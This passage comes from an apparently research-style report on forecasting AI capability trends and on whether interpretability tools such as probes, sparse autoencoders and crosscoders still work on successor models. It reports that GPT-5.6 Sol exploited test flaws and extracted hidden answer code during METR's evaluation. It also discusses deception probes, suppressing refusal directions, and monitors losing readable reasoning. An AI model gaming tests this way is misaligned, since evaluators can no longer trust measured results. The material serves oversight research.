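Even the figure of 6 points a year relies on hindsight, because Epoch's older line includes models released as late as February 2025. Only five of its record-setting models came out before o1-preview, and a straight line through those five rises by 2.3 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis that reaches back to December 2021 puts the earlier slope at 8.3 points a year. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could therefore have defended slopes that differed by a factor of more than three, and all of them would have been far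 too low.

The scores of the first reasoning models gave little sign of a break from the old trend. o1-mini scored 136.6, within the 90% prediction range of 127 to 138 that Epoch's older trend line gives for the next record-setting model. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the top of that range was about 139. So even with a trend line fitted afterwards, three months passed before a model scored clearly outside the range.

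A separate Epoch analysis fitted a line with a single bend to data from 17 record-setting models. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. This is only weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause, because the method required the two segments to meet. If progress jumped and also sped up in September 2024, this requirement would place the bend too early. The two separate lines in Epoch's later analysis differ by 4.7 points in September 2024 and, extended backwards, cross in early February of that year.

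The evidence that some acceleration occurred is stronger. Epoch compared the bent line with a straight one using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line scored better by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. It also scored better on 80% to 90% of resampled datasets. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines fitted best across those three, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. For any single measure, however, several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well. The difference matters for forecasting because a new straight line implies steady progress from here on, while a smooth curve implies that progress will keep speeding up.

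### Time horizons and cyber tasks

In METR's original series, the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared four later models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) with this trend and found that each had reached its measured horizon one to three months earlier than predicted.

When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it found much faster growth since 2024. The doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost a fifth. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

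The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to finding and exploiting security flaws. It measures horizons at an 80% success rate and gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon under these conditions was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

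| Trend | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| METR software horizon (50% success) | doubles in 7 months (3.3-fold a year) | doubles in 89 days (17-fold a year) |
| AISI cyber horizon (80% success) | doubles in 8 months (2.8-fold a year) | doubles in 4.7 months (5.9-fold a year) |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's new trend by a wide margin. AISI had tested how much its estimate depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range showed that the fit was not very sensitive to past data, but it did not indicate how far the next two models would depart from the trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks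 on every attempt. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better still, so the horizon can also change between checkpoints with the same model name.

Experienced forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, revisits predictions made in January 2026. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the researcher felt their January forecasts were "much too conservative". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and by April METR had estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours.

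However, that estimate was very imprecise. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The model had solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to set an upper limit, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artifact. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

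Cheating then made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. By November, METR's quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentioned the growing difficulty of measurement in its full title. Nobody can therefore say precisely how far above or below the old time-horizon trend line the best models are in late 2026, although the direction of the trend is not in doubt.

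### What caused the break?

The 2024 acceleration coincides with a change in training objective. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models were now trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the resulting gains had come largely without larger training runs.

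Timing alone doesn't establish a cause, but Epoch's index includes pairs of closely related models that provide some evidence. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the same pretrained model, without changing the architecture, and it scored 139.7 less than a month later. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model. The version that reasons before answering scored 144.8, and the version that answers directly scored 139.0. The gain was smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored only a point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

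GPT-4.5, by contrast, was larger than its predecessors but kept the old training objective instead of being trained as a reasoning model. It stayed close to the old trend, scoring 137.6 in February 2025, about 2 points above Epoch's older trend line and 6 below the line for reasoning models.

These comparisons explain the one-off jump better than the steeper slope that followed. A plausible explanation for the slope is that developers initially used little computing power on reinforcement learning for reasoning and could multiply it many times at modest cost. If so, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. Growth showed no sign of slowing by late 2026.

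There may instead have been a second acceleration. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and very tentatively attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

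A break of this kind would come from how a company does research, so a full description of the next model's architecture and objective would not reveal it. Outsiders might also notice it late. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. METR's case for a steeper slope depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. The difference looks smaller at OpenAI, whose internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

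### Why frontier trends can stay smooth

There is a good argument for trusting trend lines despite all this. Developers constantly change attention layers, optimizers, data and training stages, and the frontier trend already averages over these changes. The frontier is also the best result so far from any of several companies, so one company's disappointing design does not show up in the trend, while a rival's success keeps it rising. Companies also adopt a new method at different times, which spreads its effect over many releases.

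The record since 2024 partly supports this. Thirteen record-setting reasoning models, released by three companies over 21 months, lie close to the straight line Epoch drew from data it collected on 1 September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol that month, the line predicted a score between 165 and 166. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives its score as 166. A forecaster could have predicted the score almost exactly from the line and the release date, without knowing what OpenAI had changed since the previous model.

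The line fit the next result less well. Extrapolating it to 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, gave a score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch's newsletter that month put the model at 174, the top of the range. One result is not enough to establish another break. Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra had also risen to 169 by then, so scores from September and November aren't strictly comparable.

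A smooth trend at the frontier also offers little help in predicting how one model will score or how one skill will improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, two points below the trend line and slightly below a model OpenAI had released in April. GPT-6 Astra's overall score combined a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index with 164 on Epoch's software index, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had scored 167. Even with a correct forecast of the overall score, a security team or a software company would not have known what to expect.

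Test scores can rise faster than usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons for real research inside OpenAI are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that horizons at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted.

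OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports the point about level more clearly than the point about growth. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these rates gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are short by METR's standards, but they imply a doubling time of about five months. The growth rate is uncertain because OpenAI's staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

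### Building a break into the forecast

Instead of choosing between the old line and a new one, a forecaster can give a break some probability. Let $s$ be the current gain per year, $s'$ the gain per year after a break, $H$ the length of the forecast in years, and $T$ the time until the break. The total gain is

$$G = sH + (s'-s)\,\max(0,\;H-T)$$

The simplest assumption about $T$ is a constant hazard $\lambda$, meaning that a break is equally likely at any moment if none has happened yet. The chance of a break within the forecast period is then $1-e^{-\lambda H}$, and the mean gain is

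$$\mathbb{E}[G] = sH + (s'-s)\left(H - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda H}}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose a trend rises 6 points a year, and a break that would raise the slope to 14 has a hazard of 0.25 a year. Over a two-year forecast, the chance of a break is 39%. The median gain stays at 12 points, the same as on the old trend, because a break is less likely than not. The mean gain rises to 15.4 points. There is a 5% chance that the break comes within the first two and a half months, leaving almost 1.8 years at the faster pace, so the 95th percentile is 26.4 points.

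| Hazard per year | Chance of a break in two years | Median gain | Mean gain | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 12 | 13.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.25 | 39% | 12 | 15.4 | 26.4 |
| 0.50 | 63% | 16.9 | 17.9 | 27.2 |

The table leaves out the ordinary scatter of models around a trend. A forecaster who publishes only a median will often give the same number whether or not breaks are possible. Allowing for a break changes the upper tail, which matters most to someone deciding how much security to prepare. Over three years instead of two, an annual hazard of 0.25 would make a break more likely than not, so the median would change too.

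Once the hazard is above about 0.1, raising it further barely changes the 95th percentile, which depends mostly on the assumed size of the break. That size is hard to know in advance. A new slope of 14 points a year limits the gain over two years to 28 points. Because of the initial jump, however, the frontier in September 2026 was about 33 points above where the old line had stood in September 2024. Adding a jump of 4.7 points to every break raises the mean forecast to 17.3 points and the 95th percentile to 31.1, which is still below the actual gain.

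### Estimating the hazard from one or two breaks

Epoch's longer analysis covers four years and finds one break, which gives a hazard of 0.25 a year. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, that count is compatible, at 90% confidence, with any rate from about one in 78 years to one every ten months. Treating the 2025 acceleration at Anthropic as another break makes it two in about five years, or 0.4 a year, with nearly as much uncertainty. METR's and AISI's trends add little to the count, because they are based on many of the same models and would change slope for the same reasons.

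One can carry this uncertainty into the forecast instead of picking a single rate. Starting from a standard uninformative prior (the Jeffreys prior) and updating on one break in four years, the probability of no break in the next $H$ years is

$$P(\text{no break}) = \left(\frac{4}{4+H}\right)^{1.5}$$

For two years this gives a 46% chance of a break, somewhat more than the 39% from a fixed hazard of 0.25.

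Economists have faced the same problem with interest rates and inflation. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006), Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann treat the parameters of each period between breaks as draws from a common distribution, which they estimate from past periods. Their forecasts also allow for new breaks. This method suits series with many breaks. For AI capabilities, a distribution of break sizes estimated from one or two cases would mostly reflect the forecaster's prior.

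Clements and Hendry, who study why economic forecasts fail, recommend an easier precaution. After a run of errors in one direction, the forecaster restarts the forecast from the latest observation, even without understanding what changed. A forecaster who did this in December 2024, starting from o1's 142.7 and keeping the old slope, would have predicted about 154 for September 2026, which is 12 points too low instead of 20. Restarting corrects for the jump immediately, but correcting the slope takes several more releases.

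Assuming a constant hazard also leaves out what people inside a company know. OpenAI knew before September 2024 that it was training models with a new objective, and could reasonably have given a break in the trend a much higher probability than the average rate over time implied. It is difficult to say how much higher, because developers try many new methods that don't change the trend, and outsiders seldom hear about those. Anyone judging from the known successes will therefore overestimate how often a new method produces a break.

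### Perplexity as an alternative to test scores

In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended in *Perplexity and Intelligence* comparing base models, which have only been pretrained, by their log-perplexity. Every developer already measures this quantity, which is the same as the loss in a scaling law. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that its models have not trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

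GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree on limits they won't pass until they can monitor their models better.

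A developer can measure perplexity on the same text for years, whereas benchmarks become too easy and have to be replaced. But perplexity would have failed as a guide to the 2024 break. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Those models are 27 points apart on Epoch's index.

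OpenAI's perplexity curve is nearly flat from 2023 to 2025, then falls steeply in 2026. Extrapolating the flat stretch would have missed the drop, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only to a smaller extent to automation. The flat stretch may be partly an artifact, because OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact in the graph's shape.

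Forecasters could predict a model's perplexity correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. Google DeepMind researchers quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* say a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

The measure's formula uses only the probability a model gives to each true token, so one can apply it to a dense transformer, a mixture of experts or a recurrent network without knowing anything about the layers. Microsoft has shown that it can also work across companies by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

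With different tokenizers, the comparison needs a correction. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. If a model using the first has an average loss of 1.00 and a model using the second has 1.25, both have a total loss of 250, so they predict the file equally well, although the second looks 25% worse per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the difference:

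$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Both models then score 0.36. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested using this measure to compare companies, along with new test data that everyone can use. The choice of data also matters. Pachocki notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on.

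Converting units cannot correct for architectures that have different abilities at the same loss, as the convolutional and looped networks described earlier did. A shared perplexity limit would therefore be looser for a company whose architecture reasons better at a given loss. The loss of a looped model can also depend on how many passes it makes through the shared layers. Two companies would have to agree on the number of passes, or on the computing power allowed per token, to make their figures comparable.

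## Do tools that read a model's internals work on its successor?

Interpretability tools read the activity between a network's layers, while perplexity uses only a model's outputs. These tools may reveal things that outputs don't, such as signs that an answer is false. But researchers build each tool from one model's activity, and the next version may encode the same information differently.

Taylor (2026) reports in *Loss of Oversight* that linear probes, the simplest of these tools, are entering production use, while more advanced methods are still experimental. A developer who updates a model therefore needs to know whether the old probes still work, and how to tell if they don't.

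### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As text passes through a transformer, each layer adds its result to a list of numbers called the residual stream, often several thousand numbers long. To build a linear probe for truthfulness, a researcher gives the model statements labelled true or false and records this list, $h$, at one layer for the last token of each statement. The researcher then looks for a direction $w$ that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones. The probe's score for a new statement is

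$$w^\top h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$$

and a score above some threshold counts as "true".

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) improved on the simple difference by giving less weight to directions in which activity varies widely within each group. In tests on truthfulness and sentiment, their best probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the simple difference.

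Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activity while it writes, but a good probe doesn't necessarily make a good steering vector. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probes shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the simple difference did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

A probe detects only the concept that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activity into a long list of features that nobody has to specify. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use a common version:

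$$f = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_d$$

The encoder $W_e$ turns $h$ into a much longer list, and TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up one direction $d_i$ for each active feature to produce $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. Training brings $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

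### The same function in a different code

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers. In the old model, the first is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and the second is 1 for formal writing and −1 for informal. The probe for truth is $w = (1, 0)$, which reads off the first number. The developer retrains the model, and the new layer holds the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The next layer's weights have rotated to match, so the model's outputs don't change.

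| Statement | Old activity | Old probe, old model | New activity | Old probe, new model | Turned probe, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| True, informal | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| False, formal | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| False, informal | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

On the new model, the old probe classifies every informal statement as true and every formal one as false. It is right half the time, no better than guessing, but its mix of positive and negative scores still looks plausible. Rotating the probe by the same 90 degrees, to $(0, 1)$, makes it work again.

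Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give the general rule. If a layer's activity changes from $h$ to $Mh$ for some invertible matrix $M$, and the later layers undo $M$, the network computes the same function. A steering vector $v$ then has to become $Mv$, while a probe has to become $M^{-\top}w$ so that its score stays the same:

$$(M^{-\top}w)^\top (Mh) = w^\top h$$

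For a rotation, $M$ and $M^{-\top}$ are equal, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way. If the new model instead doubled the first number, a steering vector's first number would have to double and a probe's would have to halve. The language models that Murphy and Brostow studied rescale activity to a fixed length before each layer reads it, so this kind of stretching, unlike a rotation, would change what they compute.

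Two real versions never compute exactly the same function, so a perfect $M$ may not exist. If the successor starts from the predecessor's weights, though, its representations may barely change. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning left the lower layers' representations largely intact. There is no reason to expect a successor trained from new random weights to keep the old directions.

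### How similar are different models inside?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without matching up their coordinates. Both models process the same texts. For each model, the researcher makes a table of how similar its activity is for every pair of texts, and centres the table so that each row and column averages zero. Calling the two tables $K$ and $L$,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

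The two models in the example above have a CKA of exactly 1, although the old probe fails completely on the new one. A high CKA suggests that a researcher could translate a tool between two models, but the tool may still fail without translation.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if one model learns from images and another from text. If so, tools should become easier to transfer as models improve. The original evidence was mixed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend when they measured similarity with CKA.

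Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, then showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. When the number of texts is limited, wider layers raise the CKA even between representations that are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 32-layer models 1,024 chances of a high score.

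To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the input pairings and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. The same inputs were still close neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that even this overlap in neighbours falls sharply between vision and language models on larger test sets if researchers keep the number of neighbours fixed.

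These results cast doubt on a trend toward convergence, especially between vision and language. But language models resemble one another far more than chance would predict. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) measured a CKA of 0.84 at the middle layers of 11 models from five families, against 0.01 after shuffling. Murphy and Brostow compared the directions that most increase a model's chance of writing each of 1,456 words. Across 23 language models, CKA reached 0.78 in the late layers. It rose with model size up to about 1 billion weights, then levelled off.

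### Carrying a tool across with a map

To translate a tool, a researcher runs both models on the same unlabelled prompts and uses regression to find the matrix that best predicts one model's activity from the other's. The researcher then uses this matrix to convert the old probe or steering vector into one for the new model.

Chen and colleagues tried this between small and large models of the same family. A probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million weights was about as accurate on the 160-million-weight version as a probe trained directly on that version. Steering vectors that changed the language of Gemma 2's responses transferred less reliably from the 2-billion-weight model to the 9-billion-weight one. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

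Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test on 11 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and covered all 110 ordered pairs. One of their tools was a refusal direction, the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activity makes the model refuse harmless requests. Another tool scored possible answers to multiple-choice questions by how correct they looked. The team measured recovery, the mapped tool's effect as a share of the effect of a tool built in the target model.

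| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Correctness (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 98% | 88% |

A negative figure means the tool picked worse answers than the model did without it. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to reach 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. The content of the prompts mattered more than their number. The correctness tool reads a question together with a proposed answer. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a science test, but those 600 had no proposed answers.

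In the two-dimensional example, if every prompt used to fit the map is a true statement, the first number is always 2, so the regression can't learn where the new model puts information about truth. The mapped probe then comes out as zero.

With suitable prompts, model family and size made little difference to how well refusal steering transferred. Recovery averaged 102% both within and between families. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights reached 101% in one with 70 billion, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. Suppressing refusal was harder because it requires removing the direction at every layer. A single mapped direction achieved 82% of the effect of the target model's own direction, while maps fitted separately for each layer did as well as the target's own layer-by-layer directions.

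Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps between three models from different families, using only neutral text. Mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and mapped steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The original probes were almost perfect, which inflates the figure for probes. On a scale without a ceiling, the mapped probes kept 65% to 79%. Murphy and Brostow found that a pure rotation preserved 92% as much of a steering vector's pattern of side effects as the best linear map, so the difference between two models' codes may be mostly a rotation like the one in the example.

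Some of the other evidence is much weaker. Armstrong and colleagues cite a test across four model families in which a mapped misalignment direction changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes another test, over 20 pairs of models, in which mapped vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, but the baseline succeeded 65.7%.

The models in the strongest experiments also have quite similar architectures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested three ordinary language models and FLAN-T5, which has a separate network for reading its input. A learned map between the ordinary models picked out the right activity 45% to 50% of the time. The researchers concluded that transfer between models depends on their architecture.

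### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders are harder to transfer than single directions. When Chen and colleagues mapped an autoencoder from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model, it left as much as 42% of the variation in activity unexplained. It could read and write only as many dimensions of the larger model's activity as the smaller model has. But in the Pythia models, starting training from a mapped autoencoder instead of random weights cut the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy by 30% to 50%.

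An autoencoder's features also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. A researcher who trained one autoencoder on the predecessor and another on the successor could therefore find 70% of the features missing even if the model had not changed.

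The features that recur seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Groups of unstable features can still span the same directions from run to run, but each autoencoder divides those directions differently.

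Retraining the language model itself with a new seed has a similar effect. Murphy and Brostow cite early studies in which individual units rarely matched one to one between seeds, although groups of units carried shared information. A tool that relies on one unit is therefore less likely to still work after the model is retrained than one that reads a direction across many units.

### Listing what changed between two versions

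Model diffing compares the internals of two models, which could reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used it to follow how awareness of being tested emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update before release, though they didn't test this.

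A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It produces one list of feature activations $f_j$ for each text, but has a separate set of directions for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

A feature appears to be new if its direction is long in the new model and has almost zero length in the old one. Minder and colleagues tested this reasoning on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original crosscoder, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them weren't specific to it.

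Minder and colleagues traced the false findings to two faults. The original training method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a feature to zero in the base model when the feature is actually present but weak. The crosscoder can also represent one concept with a "new" feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. To detect both faults, they checked how well each supposedly new direction helped to explain the base model's activity. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts removed most of the false findings.

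The improved crosscoder found features for false claims by the user and requests for harmful instructions, among others. But over full responses, the activity it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as all its features combined.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They reserved some features for each model and made the rest shared. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature they had not known to look for, which controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

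But most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only four of five. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using crosscoders to list candidate features and then testing each one by steering. A feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that nothing changed. A feature exclusive to one model means only that the other has no matching direction, and the other may still have learned the concept.

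### Loops, state-space layers and diffusion

A new architecture can lack the part of the model that a tool reads. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size running memory. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared Mamba with a Pythia transformer of similar size and had to account for Mamba having twice as many layers, because each Mamba block combines the jobs that a transformer splits between its attention and feed-forward parts. A transformer's layer 6 therefore has no obvious counterpart in such a model for a probe to read.

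The methods themselves carry over better. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced earlier results with probes and steering vectors in Mamba and RWKV, which both keep a running memory, after building new tools for these models. It also introduced a way to steer that memory, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

But the features may be less cleanly separated. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026) found that a Mamba model represented unrelated formatting oddities with the same features, while a Pythia model used separate ones. They attribute this to Mamba's limited memory. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the effect may not hold for large ones.

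A looped model runs the same layers repeatedly, so a probe at one layer gets a separate reading on each pass. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn-3.5B, a looped model, using tools that translate intermediate activity into likely next words. The readability of the activity depended heavily on both the layer and the tool. A developer who adds loops would probably have to test a probe at each pass separately. Such testing matters more if the loops replace written reasoning, since monitors would then have less text to read.

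Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained new sparse autoencoders for these models, with separate ones for masked positions, which hold the model's guess about a missing word, and unmasked positions, where the word is already there. An autoencoder from an ordinary language model was trained without any activity from masked positions.

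Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

### Checking a tool on the new version

Suppose a probe for deception flags 2% of the old model's answers and 0.1% of the new one's. The new model may be more honest, or the probe may have stopped working, and we can't tell which from these rates alone.

For a mapped probe, a developer can first check whether the prompts used to fit the map varied the old model's activity enough along the directions the probe reads. The regression keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of each direction, where $s$ is the total squared variation in the old model's activity along that direction on those prompts and $\lambda$ is the regression's penalty on large weights. Armstrong and colleagues combine these fractions into a coverage score, the share of the tool's length that survives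 the mapping. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

The coverage score describes the old model's activity, so it can't show that the new model encodes the concept in a matching way. To check this, the developer needs labelled examples from the new model. The mapped probe should separate them by label much better than random directions do, and about as well as a probe trained on the new model. If the tool is for steering, the developer should also test its effect on behaviour, since a probe that detects a concept well can still steer the model badly.

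Retraining is often better once a developer has enough labelled examples to run this test. With 200 labelled ARC questions, a correctness tool built in the target model reached 109% of the standard native effect, against 88% for a mapped one. A refusal direction is even easier to rebuild, since the 32 prompts that helped to fit the map also produced a new direction with 97% of the native effect. Sparse autoencoders need more training on the new model in any case, and the developer then has to recheck what each feature responds to.

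Mapping saves the most effort when labels are scarce. Armstrong and colleagues' mapped ARC tool was worth about 25 labelled questions. But if a concept, such as a rare form of deception, has few labelled examples, a developer will also struggle to check whether the mapping worked. Instructing the new model to lie would provide some examples, although lying on request may look different inside the model from lying unprompted.

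All these checks require access to the new model's internal activity. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a closed model can't run them, and the developer can't run them until training has produced something to examine.

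## Does trained behaviour survive a change of training objective?

A developer can rebuild a probe for a new model, but the behaviour the probe was built to monitor may have changed too. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and follow their operators' rules, then test whether the training worked. How well those results predict the next model's behaviour depends largely on how that model acquires it.

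### Four routes from one version to the next

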